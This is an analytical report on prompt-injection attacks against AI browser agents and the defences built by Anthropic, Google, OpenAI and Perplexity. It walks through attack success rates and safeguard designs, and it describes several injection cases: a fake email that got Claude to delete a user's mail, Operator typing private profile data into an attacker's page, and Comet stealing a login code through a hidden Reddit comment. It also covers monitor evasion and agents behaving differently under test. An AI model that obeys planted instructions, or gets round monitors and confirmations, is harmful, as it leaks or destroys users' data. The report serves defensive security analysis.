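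## What did Anthropic learn between its 2024 beta and the general release of Claude in Chrome?

When Anthropic opened computer use to developers in October 2024, most of its safeguards were meant to stop users from misusing the agent. It developed classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to flag abuse. The US elections were two weeks away, so it also monitored requests for election-related activity and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

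Anthropic's safety staff identified prompt injection as a concern for the 2024 beta because Claude read screenshots from machines connected to the internet. The company left the precautions largely to developers, gave them guidance alongside its sample code, and published no attack success rate. Developers could follow that guidance because they controlled the machine the agent ran on. Few subscribers would set up a virtual machine before installing a browser extension, so Claude for Chrome needed built-in protections.

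### The August 2025 pilot

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, which announced the pilot, gave the first attack success rates for the extension. Anthropic had tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The second rate was lower than that of Anthropic's older computer-use tool, which developers had been using for ten months, though Willison (2025) called 11.2% catastrophic.

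Anthropic ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude mostly acted without asking the user. The figures therefore include any attacks that an attentive user would have stopped in the default mode.

In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude followed the instructions and deleted the user's emails without asking. The test's writer had included the line about confirmation to stop Claude from checking with the user, and a real attacker could easily do the same. With the new safeguards, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing and did not act on it.

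Some of the pilot's protections didn't depend on Claude spotting an attack. Users could grant or revoke its access to individual websites, and Anthropic blocked it from categories such as financial services, adult content and pirated content. Email wasn't blocked, and blocking it would have prevented Claude from helping with email. Claude was also supposed to ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and it kept some of these checks for very sensitive actions even in autonomous mode. Anthropic had rewritten the system prompt to cover sensitive data and had begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

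Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exist only in browsers. These included form fields hidden in a page's code, and instructions placed in a web address or a tab's title, where an agent might read them but a person probably wouldn't. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't say how many attacks it tested, but five successes in 14 would round to 35.7%. If the set was that small, the 0% is weak evidence, because even if each attack had a 10% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 23% chance that all 14 failed.

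### An attacker with 100 tries

By November 2025, Anthropic had moved from fixed test cases to an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines injection techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic compared how each model performed without safeguards, with the safeguards from the start of the pilot, and with improved safeguards.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards from the start of the pilot | Improved safeguards, November 2025 |
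|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August, the original safeguards had cut the attack success rate by more than half, but against the new attacker they cut it by only about 22% for Sonnet 4 and 5% for Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards cut it by at least 80% for every model.

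Most of the improvement came from better classifiers and a better system prompt. The classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including images, for hidden text or deceptive buttons. Anthropic also changed how the system adjusts Claude's behaviour after a detection. Opus 4.5 was harder to fool even without these additions. Anthropic attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, in which it rewarded the model for recognising instructions injected into simulated web pages and refusing to follow them.

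Anthropic said that an attack success rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk". An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰).

I doubt the attempts were independent, because some environments are much easier to attack than others and successes cluster in them. In the extreme case, attacks would always work in 1.4% of environments and never in the rest, so 100 attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. For the November test, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere between 1.4% and 76%. Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked.

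For later tests, Anthropic did publish the share of scenarios broken at least once, and the results show that successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. When Anthropic re-tested Opus 4.5 with ten attempts per scenario, 5.06% of attempts worked. Independent attempts would have broken about 41% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke 16.2%. The 76% figure is therefore probably much too high. Still, an attacker with ten attempts at a scenario succeeded about three times as often as the per-attempt rate.

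The results in the November table also rest on few environments. Each percentage comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which is equivalent to only 22 to 32 environments at 100 attempts each. A few unusually easy environments could have noticeably changed the results.

### Reducing false alarms

Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a larger version of this test, with 389 scenarios and ten attempts in each. On its own, Opus 4.6 followed 0.49% of the attacks it encountered, compared with 5.06% for Opus 4.5.

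By then Anthropic had also replaced the November safeguards with faster ones that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic. With the new safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 0.03% to 0.08%, apparently from one successful attempt to three. A difference of two in nearly 4,000 attempts could easily be chance, so Anthropic seems to have improved usability a lot with little or no loss of security.

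The reduction in false alarms is one of the few results in these documents that comes from real use. But Anthropic gave only the ratio, so outsiders can't calculate how often the November safeguards raised false alarms.

### Professional red teamers

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored close to zero on the automated test. Anthropic then worked with professional red teamers, who looked for new attacks in more complex web environments, and kept 129 of these environments out of the models' training. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts against the model worked without safeguards, and at least one of ten attempts worked in 62.8% of the environments. With the safeguards Anthropic had deployed, these figures fell to 0.5% and 3.9%. The attempts were also not independent here, since ten independent attempts with a 31.5% success rate would have produced at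 least one success in about 98% of the environments.

This result supports Anthropic's claim in November that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red beat human red teamers. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's program mostly combined known techniques, while OpenAI trained GPT-Red to invent attacks against models that were learning to resist them.

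VentureBeat reported the 31.5% under an accurate headline about Anthropic's browser agent being hijacked before safeguards engaged. Users of Claude in Chrome didn't face that rate, because the extension comes with safeguards. VentureBeat also pointed out that the model on Anthropic's API ships without them, so the 31.5% is more relevant than the 0.5% to developers who build their own browser agent on Opus 4.8 and add no defences.

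The success rate also depends on whether Claude uses extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. With extended thinking off, 17.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8 worked before safeguards were added and none worked after. Extended thinking apparently made this model easier to fool, but it had the opposite effect on Opus 4.5 in an earlier desktop test, so the results don't support a general rule about which setting to prefer.

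### The defences at general release

For the general release of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic described three defences that work at different points. The earliest is training, for which Anthropic keeps a library of injection attacks from its automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and improve the deployed safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many attacks came from each source, so the contribution of preview users is unknown.

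The next safeguard is a set of probes, detectors that Anthropic trains to scan whatever a tool returns to Claude, such as the text of a page or an email. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user where necessary. Claude still decides how to respond, so a sufficiently persuasive email might still deceive it.

The last defence is a classifier that compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. In the email case from the pilot, the user had asked Claude to process the inbox, not to delete everything, so the classifier could have stopped the deletion even if Claude had treated the message as genuine.

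Anthropic argues in its system card for Opus 5 that an attacker has to get past the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. This is better than having two detectors read the same text. But some harmful actions closely resemble the task the user requested. If a user asks Claude to pay a supplier's invoice into the account given in an email, and an attacker has altered the account number, both the text and the action may look normal.

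### From 31.5% to zero

Anthropic retired its November 2025 test because none of the attacks in it still worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. Its current test uses the professional red teamers' attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that worked against models using thinking. It combines results from the general-release announcement and the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

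| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Probes and action classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025) | n/a |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% (May 2026) | n/a |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% (May 2026) | n/a |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% (May 2026) | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | n/a | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% in the card, 3.8% in the announcement | n/a | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | n/a | 0% |
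| Fable 5 | n/a | n/a | 0.3% |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand, found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, and said it was working to fix them.

With safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. Without them, Sonnet 5 still resisted almost every attack, but Mythos 5 followed nearly a third. Users of a model like Mythos 5 would therefore have much less protection if attackers found a way past the probes and the action classifier. The card doesn't separate the effects of these two safeguards in browser use, so it isn't clear how much the classifier adds. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 0.5% to 0.08%, or from roughly six successful attempts to one.

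The row for Opus 4.5 is the most worrying. In November 2025, the safeguards of the time had cut its attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, but against professional red teamers' attacks they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The original pilot safeguards had also lost most of their effect once Anthropic brought in a better attacker. I expect the current defences to lose some of their effect too when someone designs attacks specifically against them.

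The red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models, including Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to newer models. Although adaptive attackers had found the attacks, Opus 5 faced something closer to a fixed list. When Anthropic published the system card, it was still setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5, in which participants attack the latest model directly.

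The size of the test also limits the result. If 1% of scenarios like these allowed a successful attack, a test of 129 scenarios would still find none about 27% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was suitably tentative about the result, and Anthropic itself called prompt injection "a moving target".

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with automatic approval switched on. But Trajectory Labs ran the models in Anthropic's coding agent with its own browser tools, so it didn't test the Chrome extension's safeguards. It had also optimised its attacks against Opus 4.7.

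Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. It covers coding, desktop use and other tools. Without added safeguards, the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 is clearly more robust, but the rate fell by slightly under two-thirds, compared with almost nine-tenths in Anthropic's browser test.

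### Why the percentages don't form a series

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on three occasions, with what seem to be the same safeguards, and got 1.4%, 0.21% and 16.7%. Because results for the same model varied this much, the drop from 23.6% to 11.2%, 1.4% and then 0% does not show that Anthropic has nearly eliminated the problem.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Attacks | Attempts per environment | Judge of success | Extended thinking | No added safeguards | November 2025 safeguards |
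|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated | 100 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 card, early 2026 | Automated, more scenarios | 10 | A program | Off | 5.06% | 0.21% |
| General release, 2026 | Professional red teamers | 10 | A program | On | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The number of attempts and the judge in the last row come from the Opus 5 card, which appears to describe the same test. The highest result is about 80 times the lowest, although the model was the same and, as far as Anthropic's descriptions show, so was its protection.

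The attacks probably account for most of the difference, but part of the fall to 0% could come from stricter grading. In November, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had worked. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Haiku missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted failed ones as successful. Some of the 1.4% may therefore have been failed attacks. Haiku was no longer available for this job by the general release, so Anthropic re-ran the old test with a more capable grading system and checked the successes by hand.

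Anthropic also turned thinking on for the later comparison, because users can't turn it off in Fable 5.

In most of its browser tests since November 2025, Anthropic has calculated the attack success rate using only the attacks that the model saw. If it plants 100 attacks and the agent comes across 50 of them and follows five, the rate is 10%, although only 5% of the planted attacks worked. This method stops a clumsy agent from looking safe because it never found the right page, but two models may face different attacks in the same test. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the newer models, so its rate of 17.6%, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8, doesn't establish that the older model was safer. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic removed this problem by selecting environments in which the model always sees the attack. The August 2025 announcement doesn't mention excluding attacks that the model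 never saw.

The lowest attack success rate Anthropic gives users is on its help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which reports a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in internal testing. This could be the result in the Opus 5 card, where one of 1,290 attempts (0.078%) worked against Opus 4.8 with automatic approval on. But the help page describes a test that combines known effective techniques, which sounds more like the automated attacker in the Opus 4.6 card. The rate there was also 0.08%, for the older model. Anthropic may have updated the model's name on the help page and kept the number.

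The figures 31.5%, 0.5% and 0.08% can all be correct for Opus 4.8. The first would describe the model alone, the second the model with the safeguards of May 2026, and the third the model with probes and the action classifier. All three are rates per attempt, but someone who reads "less than 0.08%" on a help page could easily mistake it for the chance of ever being attacked successfully.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that OpenAI had reported only a score for known attacks on connectors, while Google had published no rate for prompt injection. Anthropic's number looked worst largely because it had tested browser use against skilled human attackers and published the result.

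### From asking the user to approving automatically

During the pilot, Claude asked the user by default. In the version of the side panel that runs on Claude Cowork, the default is now automatic approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- **Manually approve:** Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and what it will do. Once the user approves, it works within the plan and asks again before leaving it or taking sensitive actions such as downloading a file.
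- **Automatically approve:** The action classifier replaces most of these questions. If it blocks something, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it returns to asking about every step.
- **Skip all approvals:** Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions. The 0% results don't apply to this mode.

Anthropic's main argument for automatic approval is that people are poor at checking. Its evidence comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. As with Operator's confirmations, a high approval rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably fine. But Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swap one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked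 89% of the same commands.

The testers showed approval fatigue, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having people check the classifier's work would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six commands that it had allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught about 89.6% of dangerous commands.

I find this convincing for long coding sessions but less so for browsers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they risked nothing by clicking "approve". A shell command is also harder to read than a question about whether to email a named person. And Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that people pay attention when a question is rare and important. The extension's manual mode relies on this kind of plan, so it may do considerably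 better than the testers' 13.6%.

The classifier has drawbacks. It uses up more of a subscriber's allowance, and it can process the latest screenshot, which Anthropic may keep a copy of. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the version in Claude Code with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warned against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

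### What Claude in Chrome still can't do

Anthropic has loosened one of the pilot's site restrictions. Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission, while adult sites and known piracy sites remain blocked. Other rules look stricter. In the pilot, Claude could buy things after asking, but Anthropic now lists making purchases, creating accounts, and permanently deleting emails or files among the actions Claude may not take in any mode.

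The list of prohibited actions also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which roughly describes a successful prompt injection. A model that mistakes an attacker's instructions for the user's won't detect that it is breaking this rule. The guide doesn't specify which prohibitions the software enforces and which depend on Claude's judgement. Anthropic's safety page states that users remain responsible for any purchases Claude makes on their behalf.

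The safety page also recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, and strongly advises against using the extension for medical information, legal documents, financial accounts or work accounts with sensitive company data. Anthropic's general-release announcement promotes the same extension for reaching internal dashboards and vendor portals with the user's existing logins.

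## What did Google carry over from Project Mariner into Chrome and Gemini?

Google moved Project Mariner's abilities into its later products, a plan it had announced in Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner*. It is less clear whether Google also carried over safety lessons. An October 2025 model card for Gemini's computer-use model and a December 2025 post by Chrome's security team describe the later safeguards, but neither mentions Mariner.

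### How Mariner worked

Mariner began in December 2024 as an experimental Chrome extension that ran in the user's own browser. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai, Google's chief executive, described agents that act for people "with your supervision". Mariner was fairly easy to supervise because it could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as purchases. The tab limit presumably also kept the user from browsing elsewhere while Mariner worked.

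Google said in the same post that it was training the model to put the user's instructions ahead of any planted in emails, documents or websites. It did not report how often this worked.

Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites. Google called this a state-of-the-art result but admitted that the agent was "not always accurate and slow". One task took close to 12 minutes, according to Kowatek's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*, a repost of a news report.

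In May 2025, Google moved Mariner to virtual machines, where it could run up to ten tasks at once. Users could keep using their own browser while it worked, so its slowness was less of a nuisance. But if Mariner still succeeded on 83.5% of tasks and each task were independent, all ten would succeed only about 16% of the time. Most failures would probably be unfinished tasks rather than harmful actions, but the user would still have to find out which tasks had failed.

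According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, users could check a task by watching a live view, reading a list of steps, or replaying it during or after the run. They could also pause or cancel the task, or take over the remote browser. Mariner was supposed to ask before accepting terms of service or finalising a financial transaction, and to hand control to the user when a site required a password or payment details.

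Google warned that these features might fail and that Mariner might not always ask. It told users to supervise the agent closely when it was logged in to sensitive sites, but close supervision is difficult with ten tasks running. Replays help users understand mistakes only after they happen.

Replays also created a privacy risk. Users could share a task through a link that anyone could open, and the recording showed every step except those where the user had taken over. In one of Google's examples, Mariner searches an inbox for a furniture order and then looks for someone to assemble the furniture. Sharing that task could have exposed part of the user's inbox. Google advised users to check for private data before sharing a task.

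Google invited feedback on every finished task, but its launch post, help page and product page for Mariner include no summary of what testers reported and no count of wrong clicks or needless permission requests. Such problems are likely in an early agent, but how often they occurred in Mariner is unknown.

### Gemini's computer-use model

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists risks of the model that Google offered to developers in October 2025. Google warned that the model could misread a page, click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form, and that these mistakes could leak data or cause irreversible harm. It also listed prompt injection, which it classed as deliberate misuse, and the release of harmful or sensitive information.

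Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases, downloads and messages, and to ask for confirmation when the developer's instructions required it. A separate monitoring system could block a prohibited action, require confirmation or refuse access to a site known to be dangerous. Google's terms also barred developers from bypassing required confirmations. The card doesn't include recall for confirmations, so readers can't compare Google's confirmations with Operator's.

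The new model scored 88.9% on WebVoyager's official leaderboard, 5.4 points above Mariner's original score. When Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, ran the same test, the model scored 79.9%. That nine-point gap is larger than the apparent improvement over Mariner, so the scores are weak evidence of greater accuracy. Google also emphasised speed. A chart in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* shows the model with the lowest latency of those compared, about 225 seconds, at an accuracy above 70%.

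The developer's program must provide much of the protection. According to Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, the safety system can label each action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If an action needs confirmation, the developer's program must ask the user. Google's sample code prints an explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The code is a placeholder, but an agent that used it unchanged would automatically approve every risky action flagged for confirmation.

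Developers can also switch off some of the categories that trigger confirmation. Google's example disables the "data modification" category so that an agent can archive old log files without asking. That category also covers data sharing and deletion, so disabling it may remove useful confirmations too. The optional prompt-injection detection, which scans screenshots for hidden instructions, is off by default.

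### How Chrome checks an agent's actions

Chrome's agent works in the user's own browser, as the first version of Mariner did. Parker (2025) described the security team's design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, shortly before Google launched auto browse.

A planning model reads the page and proposes the next action. Parker considered this model inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads text from strangers. Google trains it on known attacks and uses "spotlighting", which directs it to give the user's instructions priority over anything on the page. While the planner works, a classifier checks every page for injections and can stop actions based on content it flags as hostile.

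Before Chrome carries out an action proposed by the planner model, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the page's unfiltered content, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes opening a payroll site, the critic should veto the action. The critic then gives the planner feedback to revise its plan, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

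The same isolation limits what the critic can detect. Suppose a fake review leads the planner to choose an overpriced T-shirt. Adding that shirt to the cart still matches the request, and the critic doesn't have access to the review that caused the choice.

Chrome also limits where the agent can act. Browsers stop one site from reading another's data by checking each site's origin, which is roughly its address. An agent that moves between sites can defeat this protection by carrying data from one to another. Under Parker's design, Chrome therefore keeps two lists of origins for each task, one for those the agent may only read and one for those where it may also click and type. If the agent is buying ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the first list and the grocery shop on the second. The user's bank would be on neither, so a hostile comment under the recipe couldn't send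 the agent there.

A gating function with no access to untrusted page content decides which origins belong on the lists. Before the planner can visit a new site, a variant of the critic must approve it. A fixed rule also restricts model-generated URLs to known public ones, to prevent the kind of leak that OpenAI's Safe Url is meant to stop.

Google at first implemented only one part of the design, the list of read-writable origins, so the initial version didn't separate sites the agent could only read from those where it could also act. It is unclear how strictly that version limited reading. Parker said Google would adjust the system to reduce "unnecessary friction" while improving security.

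The user also has to approve some steps. Chrome asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. It also asks before the agent signs in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to saved passwords. Neither check depends on the agent recognising a risk, but the sign-in check doesn't protect accounts that are already signed in. Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message and ask the user to approve or complete the step.

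Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these security boundaries. A fixed boundary makes these reports easier to judge, because the agent either acted on a forbidden site or didn't. It is often harder to tell whether a strange purchase resulted from an attack or from the agent's poor judgement.

### What browser limits leave uncovered

Like OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT agent's terminal, a limit enforced by the browser can still work after an attack has fooled the planner. Training, spotlighting and the classifier, by contrast, all depend on a model's judgement of the text, and Parker acknowledged that the classifier can't catch everything.

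The browser's limits still depend partly on model judgement. Chrome can strictly enforce an origin list, but a model helps decide what goes on it. If the gating function wrongly approves an attacker's site as relevant to the task, Chrome will let the agent type there.

Origin limits also give little protection when the attack and the harmful action are on the same site. If a user asks the agent to answer today's emails, it must be able to read and write messages. A hostile email could contain instructions to forward private messages to the attacker, which the agent could do without leaving the mail site. Chrome would then depend on the classifier, the critic and the confirmation before sending. The critic is most likely to catch the attack when the user's request is specific, because forwarding old messages clearly doesn't answer today's. A vague request to "deal with my inbox" would give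 it much less to check against.

Other attacks come from outside the web page. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that a hostile browser extension could manipulate agents in Chrome and several other browsers.

Google uses a similar mix of checks for the Gemini agent, which by default browses and runs code on isolated virtual machines in Google's cloud. Google says in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* that it applies fixed rules to outgoing links because no detector catches every prompt injection. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before the planner reads them, and another agent decides which high-impact actions need confirmation. A separate system checks code before it runs, partly to stop unsafe shortcuts the agent might take even when no one is attacking it. Isolation protects the user's computer, but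 an agent with access to the user's email can still leak messages from a virtual machine.

By August 2026, Google was marketing Chrome's design to businesses, and Google Cloud called the browser one of the easiest and safest places for employees and agents to work together. Cyber Security 360's *Con l'architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* reports that the critic, the origin limits and human confirmation were still the main safeguards, and that Google acknowledged prompt injection as an unsolved problem. Chrome's browser history also marks the pages an agent visited on its own, which should help companies investigate incidents. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reports that when auto browse reached India in October, Google warned consumers that web pages could contain instructions meant to manipulate agents.

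### What Google has published about its tests

Google has described Chrome's defences in more detail than it has reported its test results. Its automated testers build malicious websites in a sandbox. They start with attacks written by security researchers and use language models to produce variations. They prioritise attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements or social media posts, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as stealing credentials. Parker wrote that the attack success rate gives engineers immediate feedback on each change, so Google had these rates by December 2025, but Parker included none of them.

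Google has since described a larger test environment, with thousands of simulated websites. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, an obviously artificial web address may lead a model to treat the task as a test and behave differently. Google therefore lets the agent enter a real address, such as YouTube's, and secretly redirects it to a local copy. Engineers can run the same attack repeatedly from an identical starting point without harming a real site. This should make Google's internal comparisons more reliable, though outsiders would benefit only if they could see the results.

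Google DeepMind (2025) tested spotlighting, classifiers and other defences against prompt injection on Gemini, and found that simple ones showed promise against basic attacks that didn't adapt. It also reported that training had significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance. The accompanying paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), concerns a model that uses software tools to reach the user's data. It is useful evidence about the underlying model, but it predates Chrome's critic and origin limits, so it can't show how well they work.

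Neither the computer-use card of October 2025 nor Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card published in May, gives an attack success rate. The May card lists a score of 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, so Google had already tested the model on computer tasks by then. The card's automated safety results mostly concern disallowed content and unjustified refusals, and Google gives them only as changes from the previous model.

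When Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June, it said it had trained the model against prompt injection. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google didn't support this with published research or red-team results. VentureBeat had also found that spring that Google had published no prompt injection rate.

That finding may be out of date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists later cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and one for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated on 13 October. VentureBeat's comparison doesn't show that these cards also lack attack rates.

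### Which safeguards came from Mariner?

Several of Mariner's features have counterparts in Chrome.

| | Mariner, December 2024 | Mariner, from May 2025 | Chrome's design, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | User's browser, active tab only | Virtual machines, up to ten tasks | User's browser |
| Purchases | User gives final confirmation | User confirms the transaction | User approves or completes the last step |
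| Passwords | Not given | User takes over to enter them | User approves sign-in; model can't read saved passwords |
| Limits on where it acts | Active tab | Handover on certain sites | Approved origins; approval for sensitive sites |
| Separate check of each action | Not given | Not given | User Alignment Critic |

The similarities don't show that Google learned these safeguards from Mariner's testers. Google had built confirmations into Mariner before the preview began, and OpenAI used them in Operator a month later. Asking before a purchase is also an obvious precaution for any agent that can spend money.

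Parker traced Chrome's origin limits to the browser's existing separation of websites. He attributed the critic partly to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project, and to the "dual-LLM" pattern, which separates a model that reads untrusted text from one with more authority. Mariner may also have influenced the team's choices, but the documented sources are browser security and research on prompt injection. Mariner's active-tab rule and Chrome's origin limits both restrict where the agent can act, but the rule, as Google described it, didn't restrict which websites Mariner could open in that tab.

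Parker also wrote that it was hard to get the balance right in a first version "without seeing how users' tasks interact with these guardrails". Trusted testers had started using Mariner a year earlier. Google could have learned from them which tasks people wanted an agent to do, but apparently not how often Chrome's new limits would interrupt those tasks.

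## What did outside researchers find, and how did the operators respond?

Outside researchers successfully attacked Operator, Comet and Atlas while each product was new. Most published one or two demonstrations without a success rate, so their reports show what an attack could do to a user but not how often it would work.

### Operator typed without asking

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had extracted Operator's system prompt, paid $200 in 2025 for a month of access to the research preview. His Embrace The Red blog post *ChatGPT Operator* describes how he got the agent to disclose private profile details from websites where it was signed in, including an email address that Hacker News keeps private and an address and phone number from Booking.com. He attacked his own sessions, so he exposed no one else's data.

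Rehberger had noticed that Operator often asked for approval before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. He planted instructions in a public thread on GitHub, a site for software projects. Operator followed them, fetching the details and typing them into a page he controlled. The page captured the text without it being submitted, so Operator never reached the step where it would usually have asked for approval. OpenAI's rules required confirmation before the final step of a task with "external side effects", and Operator apparently didn't count typing as such a step.

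Confirmation prompts stopped most of the researcher's attempts to change account settings. In one early test the agent changed his GitHub status without asking, but he couldn't reproduce this. Many of the warnings he saw were vague because they didn't identify which text on the website might contain conflicting instructions.

Some of Rehberger's tests also set off the prompt-injection monitor. When he waited a few days, refined the attack and tried again, it often worked at first. OpenAI had once updated the monitor within a day of a red-teaming session, but he saw no sign that the monitor had learned from his failed attempts.

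He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two more weeks and then stopped. OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed, so it's unclear whether it fixed the general weakness or blocked only his scenario. The fix had held for about a week when he published, and he thought other ways past the monitor very likely existed.

### Comet's incomplete fixes

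Brave, which makes a competing browser, found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet that could let an attacker take over a user's account. It reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, sixteen days after Comet's first, limited release. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a demonstration in which the user only had to ask Comet to summarise a Reddit page. A comment on the page contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed. It requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted it where the attacker could see it.

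Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The browser's usual separation of websites didn't help, because the agent opened both sites as the user.

Perplexity put a first fix in place on 27 July, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published a post about it on 20 August. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. The post doesn't mention a final fix. Six weeks after the post was published, Perplexity made its Comet browser free to everyone.

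In October, Brave described two more attacks, according to *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025). Commands hidden in an image could take effect when a Comet user took a screenshot. In Fellou, another AI browser, opening a malicious page was enough to trigger its commands. The article includes no response from the maker of either browser.

Brave's work matters more for Comet than it would for Operator, because Perplexity had published so little about Comet's safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places Comet at the highest level of autonomy in its survey and finds no published safety results or documented third-party testing for it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but that research didn't test Comet itself.

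Brave recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check each action against the user's request, ask before sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later account of the same research, claims that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in Atlas. Atlas's logged-out mode resembles the last recommendation, but OpenAI's Operator already used confirmations six months before Brave's report, so it is hard to tell how much of Atlas's design came from Brave.

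### Atlas in its first week

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025, with agent mode as a preview. The same day, a researcher who goes by P1njc70r got ChatGPT to output a phrase of his choosing by hiding the instruction in a Google Doc, according to Futurism's *Agent Grift*. The phrase was harmless, but the trick showed that text in a document could override what the user wanted.

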